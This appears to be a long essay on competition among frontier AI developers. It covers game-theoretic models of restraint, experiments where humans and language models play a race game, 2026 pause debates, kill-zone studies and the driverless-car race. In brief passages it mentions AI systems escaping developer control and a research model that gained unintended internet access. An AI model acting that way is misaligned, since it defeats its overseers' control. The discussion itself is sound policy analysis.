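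Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, so *g* is 0.5, and two racing firms' profits would each grow by 4% a year. The condition then requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5 × 4%, or 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, keeping pace is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit. At a 2% hazard, racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + 0.02), also 12.5 times. At a 3% hazard, racing is worth only about 11 times.

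Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% risk of extinction within a decade, or a little over 1% a year. On these invented growth figures, that risk would be too low to slow down Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, which care only about profit. Executives who also worried about the rest of humanity would slow down at a lower risk.

Restraint also depends on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose that the 4% comes from an α of 10% and a β of 6%. The model then has three regions:

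- Below 2% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Either firm could abandon a joint slowdown and do better by racing, whatever its rival did.
- Between 2% and 5%, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Both firms would be better off slowing down together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 5%, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. The danger is high enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

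The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up the growth from its own progress and is still harmed by its rival's progress. The range in which either outcome is possible is therefore wider when rivals harm each other more. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because firms gain less from racing. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the boundaries would be 1% and 2.5%.

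In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races. The leader also races until it reaches a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until its rival or safety catches up. If the leader is exactly at the threshold, it slows to speed *g* instead of stopping. With *g* at 0.5, a leader three months of progress ahead would then keep its lead for six months, after which the two firms would advance at the same speed. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops. For example, a frontier two years of full-speed work above the threshold would need a four-year pause, and existing models would remain dangerous throughout.

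The follower's sprint does no harm in this model because risk depends only on the frontier's distance from the threshold. A firm that is behind adds no risk, and once it catches up it has the same reason to stop as the leader. Both assumptions are doubtful for real companies. Two developers with equally capable models can have very different safeguards, so one's threshold may be well below the other's. Catching up also gives a careless company the ability to do damage that only a careful one could have done before. If the follower publishes its weights, many more people gain that ability. The model shows how a careful leader might lead another self-interested firm to show restraint, but it leaves out the dangerous developer that most worries both sides of this debate.

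Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that keeps its newest models private can race for months before its rival notices, and by then it has a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest delay between developing a model and revealing it at which neither of two firms gains by cheating. On the figures above, that limit is nearly five years with a constant hazard of 3% a year whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and about five months with a hazard of 2.1%. Secrecy therefore matters most when restraint is barely worthwhile. Placing outside evaluators in the companies would shorten the actual delay.

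### People and language models in a simulated race

Most of this theory assumes that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played rival technology companies online, in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a 100-point prize.

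Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which meant losing everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, and reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always did. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. For example, a player in the 60% group who made three unsafe choices in nine rounds and won would have a 20% chance of leaving with nothing.

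The researchers had preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group did not choose unsafe development less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of people's risk preferences did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group and then looked for other patterns, so the findings that follow are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607 in the fullest statistical model, so a player who would otherwise have made an unsafe choice half the time would make one about 65% of the time after an opponent did. This finding held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's previous choice.

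The evidence about position is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice, with a coefficient of −0.296. That would cut a 50% chance to about 43%. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out what players had done in the first round. Players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent became slightly more likely to make another as their lead grew.

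The design also makes it hard to apply the findings to a careful leader. Both players take the same number of turns and unsafe steps are longer, so a player can get ahead only by choosing unsafe steps more often. Anthropic's supporters say it has reached the front while taking more care than its rivals, which no player in the experiment could do. Losing players also had little to fear from unsafe choices because the setback threatened only winners, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt the losers too.

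Imitation may be the more useful finding, because it could work in either direction. If developers copy the other side's last move, a visibly careful leader would make its rivals somewhat more careful, and a leader that dropped a safeguard would make them somewhat less so. But Fernández Domingos and Han do not claim to have shown cause and effect, since each choice in the game depends on everything that happened before it.

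Field evidence on how rank affects risk-taking comes mainly from sport. In 2012, the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt and so reveal how much risk they are taking. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. This fits the theory's frustrated but capable laggard fairly well. However, a weightlifter who fails harms nobody else. Weightlifters also choose within minutes, whereas a company can reconsider over months and has engineers, lawyers and a board who may object.

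In August, Fernández Domingos and Han joined a larger team that ran the same race with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models differed greatly. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on the gap between the players, while those of Claude Sonnet 5, like people's, depended mainly on what the opponent had just done.

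In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time in first place and 33% of the time in last place, much as the theory of the desperate laggard predicts. When the researchers told it that the company's executive was at the bold end of a scale of risk attitudes, it made unsafe choices more often in first place (63%) than in last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

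Some of the models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not run the same main test on the larger models. Because the result changes with one sentence in the prompt, it is weak evidence of how companies behave. But if companies let AI agents advise on competitive decisions, it would matter which model they used and how they described the company to it.

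### Pauses and promises in 2026

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk all voiced support soon after Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. This is some evidence for the deterrence view, because one leading developer argued publicly for restraint and its main American rivals agreed instead of mocking the idea or promising to exploit it. If both racing and restraint are possible for the industry, statements like these might even make restraint more likely, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the others.

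But each executive could make such a statement without slowing anything. The agreement the companies signed at the White House that month did not restrict their speed. An executive who expects governments to impose a slowdown also has a reason to welcome it early and help design it. Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government rules could mainly protect the existing companies and their profits. If so, pacing would keep out new companies whether or not they were dangerous.

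On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic delayed its next large pretraining run.

No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did, or to have sped up to take advantage. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new models that autumn, and OpenAI was still roughly level with Anthropic in November. This is weak evidence of how anyone responded, because the companies had started work on these models well before, and a decision made in October might not affect a release until the following year. But OpenAI's position in November does suggest that a developer can stop for a week or two without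 losing its place, even in a very close race.

OpenAI's pauses were also a poor test of whether restraint spreads, because OpenAI was dealing with its own problems. It did not offer to stay paused if others joined, so a rival that also stopped would have gained nothing in return. Anthropic's delay was even harder to respond to, because other companies cannot see that a training run has been delayed and may find out only when a model comes out later than they expected. As with secret progress, rivals cannot respond to what they do not know about, so a company that slows down in private gets no credit for it.

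The word "pacing" also covers quite different plans. One popular version relies on safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Outside auditors would judge each argument, and a company that failed to convince them would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly stops at a chosen distance from the safety threshold, but both firms in the model can see exactly where that threshold is.

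Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to let progress continue, so he expects companies to go on "dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that blocking deployment would come too late for some dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods before it had built anything an auditor would reject. If he is right, rivals could all adopt safety-case-based pacing without any of them slowing down.

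In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause first, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

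### Whether to spend a lead or pause first

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument with his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that people at frontier companies should stop at once, whatever their competitors do, and warn the public. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his second choice is for the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange a pause among themselves.

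Scott Alexander had already complained that people confuse a joint pause with a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps proposing that America and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused. The first speaker also points out that existing chatbots could keep running in both countries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and opposes only those who campaign mainly or solely for unilateral stopping. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, but that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

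Alexander wants a fallback in case the pauses fail. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes this "Plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). The careful companies would move as fast as they could, build very powerful AI well before anyone else, and use the time gained to make it safer. They would release it just before less careful companies overtook them. Buterin is a critic, but the plan he describes is a recognisable form of the deterrence view, in which a developer builds a lead so that it has time to work on safety.

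The economist Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that companies reduce the danger through expensive measures, such as monitoring training more closely or waiting when something looks risky. They can afford these only if they have some lead and some market power. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting to use the lead looks safer to him than to people who expect the danger sooner.

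Plan C depends on how a company gets its lead. Suppose a careless rival will build a dangerous model in 24 months whatever the leader does, and the leader can build one in 20. The leader then has four months to study the dangerous model itself, which may teach it more than studying weaker ones, and the world faces the danger no earlier than it otherwise would. Now suppose the leader's progress helps or frightens the rival, so that the rival needs only 22 months. The leader then has two months to study the model, and everyone else has two months less to prepare. If the rival also finishes in 20 months, the leader has no time to study the model before the rival has one, and everyone else has four months less to prepare. The plan works only if the leader can speed up without speeding up its rivals, and holders of the invitation view deny that it can.

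People also disagree about how large the lead is. CA23 expects that Anthropic would have less than a month for alignment. The near tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November also suggests a short lead. But the size of the lead depends on which rivals count as reckless. If Anthropic trusts nobody else, it can use only its few weeks over OpenAI. If it regards OpenAI and Google as careful enough, and all three agree to wait, they have until the next developer catches up. For the best Chinese models, that gap has averaged seven months since 2023. Even seven months is far less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

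Buterin's main objection to Plan C is moral, but it also bears on how rivals would react. He writes that Plan C is much kinder in tone than openly domineering arguments for American supremacy in AI, but that both amount to saying powerful AI is dangerous, so the good side should hurry to build it first. Rivals who don't accept that Anthropic is the good side may fear its lead, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, that fear makes a capable follower more willing to take risks.

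The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), arguing that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of stopping alone. In the version Irving prefers, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and invites other companies and countries to help improve its definition of a pause. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training.

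A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every developer. It can also keep selling its existing models, so its income need not stop. Suppose a company that is one month ahead pauses for a month. If nobody follows, it resumes level with its nearest rival, having gained a month of extra safety work. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that its example leads everyone to pause for two years, the average gain is 1.2 months of extra time for the whole world. These figures are invented. A supporter of Plan C could also answer that a month's lead is worth more later, when the company has a truly dangerous model to study.

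Irving and Alexander also disagree about which promise companies would find easier to make. Alexander treats a promise to pause if others do as strictly easier to get than an unconditional pause, since it seems to commit a company to less. Irving disagrees, because a company that makes a conditional promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. A chief executive can at least simply order the company to stop first.

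This is a fair point against waiting for a perfect agreement, but Irving's own plan has a weaker form of the same problem. The pausing company has to decide whether its rivals have joined in, when they can keep developing AI in private for months. A rival might delay one training run, as Anthropic has done, while moving its computing power to another. The pausing company's investors would probably see any such doubt as a reason to resume, while its safety staff might see it as a reason to extend the pause.

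Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to both Irving and Alexander. When racing and restraint are both equilibria, a leader's rival may catch up and then stop if the leader slows down, as Irving hopes. If the rival has settled on racing, the leader merely gives up its lead, as Alexander fears. In one numerical example, a leader that slows until a committed racer catches up loses about 1.5% of the total value of its future profits, compared with racing from the start. That is a small loss for finding out what kind of rival it has, though the example starts with a narrow lead and the frontier exactly at the safety threshold. The estimate wouldn't apply to a company whose models were already well beyond what it could control, because its pause would have to last much longer before either firm could safely move on.

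## Whether incumbents keep newcomers out, in other fields and in AI

A company that decides not to enter a market rarely announces it, so nobody can count the developers that a leader has deterred. Economists and ecologists have the same problem with other incumbents, and they deal with it by comparing many markets or patches of land where the incumbents differ in strength. Driverless cars are a single case, but a better documented one, because a lawsuit made some of the rivals' private messages public. Another lawsuit did the same for the founding of OpenAI.

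### Start-ups near the technology giants

Venture capitalists sometimes speak of a "kill zone" around the largest technology firms, where no start-up is worth funding. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, looked for one around the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018, including YouTube, WhatsApp and Waze. For each purchase, they found start-ups with business descriptions similar to the acquired company's and measured their share of all venture investment in software.

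Over the next three years that share fell by more than 40%. The fall was steeper near companies that could have replaced part of Google's or Facebook's business (76%) than near companies whose products complemented it (34%). After 178 large software purchases by other buyers, the equivalent share rose by more than 40%. However, a regression covering both groups shows some decline after those purchases too, so these figures overstate the contrast.

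Kamepalli and colleagues explain the fall in investment through early adopters. Enthusiasts try a new social network first, and ordinary users follow to be where other people are. But learning a new service takes effort, and enthusiasts who expect Facebook to buy it can wait and get its improvements on Facebook. The new service then attracts fewer users, so it is worth less on its own and Facebook can buy it cheaply. Founders and investors who foresee this put their money elsewhere, even though one would expect a rich buyer to encourage founders to start companies in the hope of selling them.

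Most of this explanation does not apply to language models. A chatbot does not become much more useful when a user's friends also use it, and as Fradkin found, popular apps already use several companies' models at once. Kamepalli and colleagues expect the kill zone to shrink when users can switch easily between services. In their model, incumbents also discourage start-ups by copying the start-ups' features. That may happen to small companies that build products on Claude or ChatGPT, but those companies are customers of the frontier developers and are not trying to replace them.

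Larger studies disagree about whether kill zones exist. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann compared product markets where six technology giants had bought a company with similar markets where they had not. In both the United States and the European Union, the rate at which new companies entered fell by over 20% relative to the comparison markets within five years of a giant's first purchase. But in the United States, the giants had bought into markets with unusually high entry, and much of the fall brought those markets back to the level of the others. Koski and colleagues matched markets on their recent growth to reduce this problem, but some of the decline may still be the normal slowdown after a surge of new companies.

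Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found the opposite effect. They matched 2,023 American start-ups acquired between 2014 and 2016, by buyers of all kinds, with similar start-ups that stayed independent. Venture investment in businesses close to the acquired ones roughly tripled relative to the comparison group, and purchases by the technology giants had about the same effect as other purchases. The effect was strongest where few start-ups were already operating. They interpret the increase as a response to the buyer spending its own money, which shows other investors that the market is worth entering. The invitation view holds that a leading AI company's success attracts imitators in the same way.

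The timing of the measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Bauer and Prado (2023), in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, examined 392 purchases by big tech companies and found that American venture funding in the same segment was about 31% higher over the following year. Most of the increase came in the first two quarters and then faded. In a stricter causal test, only the first purchase in an American segment had an effect. The decline that Koski and colleagues report took several years to appear. A large purchase could well attract investors at first and leave them facing a stronger incumbent later.

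All four studies measure what happens after a dominant company buys something, not the effect of its dominance. The evidence on dominance itself also conflicts. Kamepalli and colleagues found less funding in general in the areas where Google and Facebook made purchases, which might mean that the two companies were already crowding out start-ups. Koski and colleagues found more funding and more entry in such American markets before the first purchase. None of the studies measured how careful the newcomers were, so even if they proved that a kill zone exists, we still wouldn't know whether it keeps out the dangerous ones.

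### Which followers competition spurs

A leader also affects how hard existing firms try to overtake it. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by profit margins, since thin margins suggest strong competition.

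Aghion and colleagues found that innovation was highest at a middling level of competition. Their fitted curve peaks at an average margin of about 5% of sales. An industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer. Because innovation can itself change how much competition there is, they also used changes in competition that came from outside, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and the curve kept its shape.

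They explain it by how far apart firms are technologically. In an invented example, a firm with a technological lead earns 60, a firm that is behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 40 each if competition is mild. A level firm then gains 20 by pulling ahead, and a laggard gains 40 by catching up. If competition is fierce and two level firms earn only 15 each, pulling ahead gains a firm 45 and catching up gains it only 15. So fierce competition makes level firms innovate harder and discourages laggards from trying to catch up.

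Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to level, so a price cut by any of them should push the other two to work faster on their next models and make the race less attractive to a company a year behind. Stafford and colleagues similarly concluded that followers with a real chance of winning take risks, while distant ones hold back. The British evidence concerns patents, though, and a firm can innovate quickly without being reckless. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Some studies of other countries found that competition raises innovation, some that it lowers it, and some the same hump-shaped pattern.

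### Invaders that establish themselves but stay rare

Ecologists call the ability of resident species to hold back newcomers *biotic resistance*. Unlike economists, they can often test it by experiment, for example by sowing an invader both in plots cleared of residents and in plots left intact. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, pooled published results on plants. They found that competing plants, a diversity of residents and plant-eating animals all greatly reduced how well invaders established themselves and grew, but that soil fungi did not.

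Yet Levine and colleagues found little evidence that residents repelled an invasion completely. More often they kept the invader less abundant once it had arrived. Competition can greatly reduce an invader's numbers without excluding it. Suppose each invading plant would leave 10 surviving offspring on bare ground, and competition from residents kills 80% of them. Each plant still leaves two offspring, so the population doubles every generation. Growing from 10 plants to 10,000 takes about ten generations instead of three. To exclude the invader, the residents would have to kill more than 90% of the offspring.

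If AI incumbents resemble resident plants, they will probably slow newcomers and limit their market share but not keep them out. How much this helps depends on the type of harm. Fraud and harassment probably increase with the number of people using a careless developer's model, so keeping that developer small would help. But a single user who gets help with a biological weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case the developer's market share hardly matters.

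The comparison with ecology can also help us judge only how well a leader obstructs newcomers, not how many it attracts. Investors and engineers decide to enter a field after seeing how the leader is doing, whereas seeds don't arrive because the resident plants are doing well.

### Waymo and the companies that chased it

Driverless cars are the closest industrial parallel to frontier AI, because the technology can kill people and the early leader had a reputation for caution. Google started its project in 2009 and renamed it Waymo in 2016. An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

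Uber entered largely out of fear that a competitor with no drivers to pay could undercut its fares. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said that Uber had to be the first to offer driverless rides to survive, Fortune (2018) reported. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's project, was just as impatient. He complained to Google's co-founder Larry Page that the team was too slow, partly because of "risk aversion", in a message that came out at a later trial and was published by The Verge. Levandowski left around the start of 2016 and founded a driverless-truck company, Otto, which Uber bought within months for $680 million, according to CBS News.

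Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken trade secrets. Uber denied using any of Google's technology. The Drive reported that Waymo's lawyers produced texts at the trial in which Levandowski told Kalanick that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find" and that he saw the work as a race they needed to win. Kalanick had agreed with him that "second place is first loser", according to *Ex-Uber CEO grilled about old texts in high-tech heist case* (2018). Kalanick did not dispute the messages and recalled hearing that phrase from his high-school football coach. The companies settled in February 2018. A month later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later criticised Uber's safety procedures, and the company gave up the project at the end of 2020.

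This history gives the invitation view some support. Uber rushed its effort because it feared Google's lead, and an engineer who left Google partly because of its caution then sped up Uber's work. But Uber would have had as much reason to worry about a careless company that was about to launch driverless taxis, and perhaps more, since a careless company might have launched sooner. Waymo's lawyers also selected the texts to show Uber at its worst.

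Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, failed in a similar way. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had been competing with Waymo, the leader, in San Francisco and expanding quickly into other cities, so pressure from Waymo may have contributed, but there is no evidence of this as direct as the Uber texts.

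Tesla still competes with Waymo in robotaxis but uses a different method. It started with driver-assistance software in cars it had already sold and has gradually removed the human. Waymo calls that route a "false summit" (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). If Waymo's example had shaped Tesla's choices, their methods would probably be more similar. Tesla's approach makes commercial sense for a carmaker with millions of cars on the road, whoever leads in robotaxis.

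Tesla's fleet grew fast in 2026 but remains much smaller than Waymo's. In one October week, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor on board, compared with Waymo's average there of about 406,000 a week in the spring, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, counted 558,000 miles nationwide in Tesla's best week and a weekly average of 3.9 million for Waymo.

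It is too early to say how safe Tesla's robotaxis are. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that in July the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incident. At the human crash rate in the Waymo study, a fleet no safer than ordinary drivers would average about 1.5 crashes over that distance and have roughly a one-in-five chance of none. If "notable" leaves out minor crashes, the record is even weaker evidence of safety. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argues from federal reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since risen faster than its mileage, but this is one critic's reading of a short record.

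Waymo, the careful leader, has stayed in front for over a decade. Two of the companies that hurried after it left because of serious accidents, not because of Waymo's hold on the market. The public could see those accidents, regulators could punish the companies, and the harm was small enough for the industry to carry on and learn from it. AI developers may face the same consequences after moderate accidents. But if a developer's first serious accident is a catastrophe, there is no such opportunity to respond and learn. Regulators also cannot recall an open-weight model the way they can take a car off the street.

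### Why people founded the rival AI companies

DeepMind was an early test of the deterrence view. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried about its dangers. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time checking their work because nobody would be racing them. Google bought the company in 2014.

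If that was the plan, it lasted about five years. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI with several others that December. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made the email public, along with a 2017 message from co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's purpose was partly to avoid a dictatorship based on AI, and mentioned Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. Alexander thinks that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" with DeepMind.

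These emails are the best direct evidence for the invitation view, because the founders wrote them privately at the time and named the leader they were reacting to. They worried that one company, and perhaps one man, would control the technology, and DeepMind's interest in safety did not reassure them. A careless Google would have given them at least as much reason to act, so the emails show that dominance provoked entry but provide little evidence about the effect of caution.

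Later founders gave other reasons. Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI took too little care, and Alexander notes that most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in its 2022 funding round came from people who found its safety case convincing. Musk started xAI in 2023, complaining that OpenAI had trained its chatbot to be politically correct and promising one that would seek the truth. Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to shield the work from commercial pressure. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 to make AI easier to understand and customise.

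The Chinese entrants mostly had different motives. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told interviewers that he was curious about intelligence and that China could not remain a follower forever. Meituan and Xiaomi can use their own models in their large businesses. American leadership in general may have prompted all three to enter, but nothing suggests they would have stayed out if the American leader had been less careful.

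Of these founders, only Musk seems to have objected to anything like caution, and he objected to restrictions on what a chatbot may say, not to tests for dangerous capabilities. Founders also choose their public reasons partly to attract staff and investors, and calling rivals unsafe attracts them better than admitting a wish to get rich. Former OpenAI staff started three of these companies, which may be more informative than anything they said. A leading developer trains people who can later compete with it, and investors will pay heavily for their experience.

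Some people in the AI safety movement go further and suspect that their own early warnings started the race sooner, by convincing ambitious founders that AI was the most important thing they could work on. This is hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, from 2011, and the breakthrough that convinced the industry that neural networks were valuable came from the University of Toronto in 2012. Large companies would have pursued the technology without DeepMind, though possibly a few years later.

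Alexander's essay also makes the opposite case, that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety. He named Facebook and Salesforce, neither of which is among the three leading developers today. Salesforce now sells products that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is how deterrence would look in practice, with a company that could have tried to build its own frontier model paying to use another company's instead. But Salesforce probably did this because it was cheaper, and it would have done the same if the leading developer had been careless about safety.

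### What holds followers back and what helps them

Computing power is the most obvious barrier. Most of it is in the United States, and the leading companies can use their revenue and high valuations to buy more. But a rich newcomer can catch up quickly, as xAI did. xAI says it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days. In July 2025, two years after the company was founded, its Grok 4 model briefly led Artificial Analysis' ranking. Entry-deterrence theory assumes that a newcomer cannot quickly match an incumbent's capacity, but the richest newcomers can.

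Incumbents mostly do keep out AI start-ups that lack a billionaire backer. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI set out to train their own large models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's leaders, and Google rehired Character.AI's founders. Koski and colleagues call such deals "quasi-mergers", because the larger company hires the staff and licenses the technology without buying the firm. The deals reduced the number of independent developers, but they also paid investors and founders well, which encourages others to try, as Salant argued about patents.

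The same large companies have financed new competitors. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's growth, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. Companies that own data centres want models to run in them, which gives them a reason to fund newcomers, even though incumbents can also use their money to keep newcomers out.

Falling prices favour followers, because a leader can charge a high price for a new ability only briefly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs a dollar to use today will cost about 53 cents in three months, 28 cents in six and 8 cents in a year. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a difficult science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents.

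These figures measure the cost of running a model, not of developing one. Users can soon get last year's abilities almost for nothing, but a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier still has to pay for research and training at this year's scale. Falling prices may even protect the leaders, because a follower that sells older abilities earns very little to spend on its next model.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, reduces the cost of development itself. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost only about $240,000. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. Both accusers have an interest in attributing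 their rivals' progress to imitation, and the number of exchanges isn't enough to tell how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake the stronger model, so it better explains how a developer could stay within a few months of the leader than how one could take the lead.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, which is close enough for many American companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk, want to keep the models out of federal contracts, and warn that removing them later would take years.

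Airbnb and DoorDash could easily afford Claude or GPT, so their choice is strong evidence that the leaders do not hold all the customers a newcomer would need. It is weaker evidence that the newcomers are earning much, because a company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines without paying the developer. A Chinese developer could become very popular in America this way and still depend on investors, a parent company or the state to fund its next training run.

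### Selling a model and reaching the frontier

Entering the market is now fairly easy, as Meituan's success shows, and no incumbent, careful or not, has prevented it. But few newcomers reach the frontier. Of the companies founded since 2020, only Anthropic and xAI have led a major ranking, and both had billions of dollars. The three leading companies in December 2026 were all at least five years old.

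Whether entry at the frontier matters more than entry behind it depends on the level of capability at which the danger begins. Suppose any model above some fixed level can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a leading model reaches that level in January, the best open-weight model will reach it around April at the present lag, or by August if the lag is as long as it has been in cybersecurity. More developers then pass the level every few months, and it matters little that they are all behind the leader. For this kind of misuse, a leader that keeps rivals from the frontier but not from the market only delays the danger.

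Other dangers appear first in the most capable models. A system that can escape its developer's control, or greatly speed up its own improvement, will probably be built first by a leading company, where nobody has experience with anything similar. A follower's model is less worrying in this respect if the leaders have found out how such models fail and the follower learns from their findings. These dangers depend mostly on how many frontier developers there are and how they behave, and high costs seem to keep the number low.

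Keeping out one more frontier developer might help less than expected. In Gan's illustrative model, a fourth laboratory adds only a few percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, whereas a common speed limit removes most of that chance. The leader's caution also has little to do with why there are so few frontier developers, since the cost of chips would keep out the same start-ups even if the most reckless of the three laboratories led.

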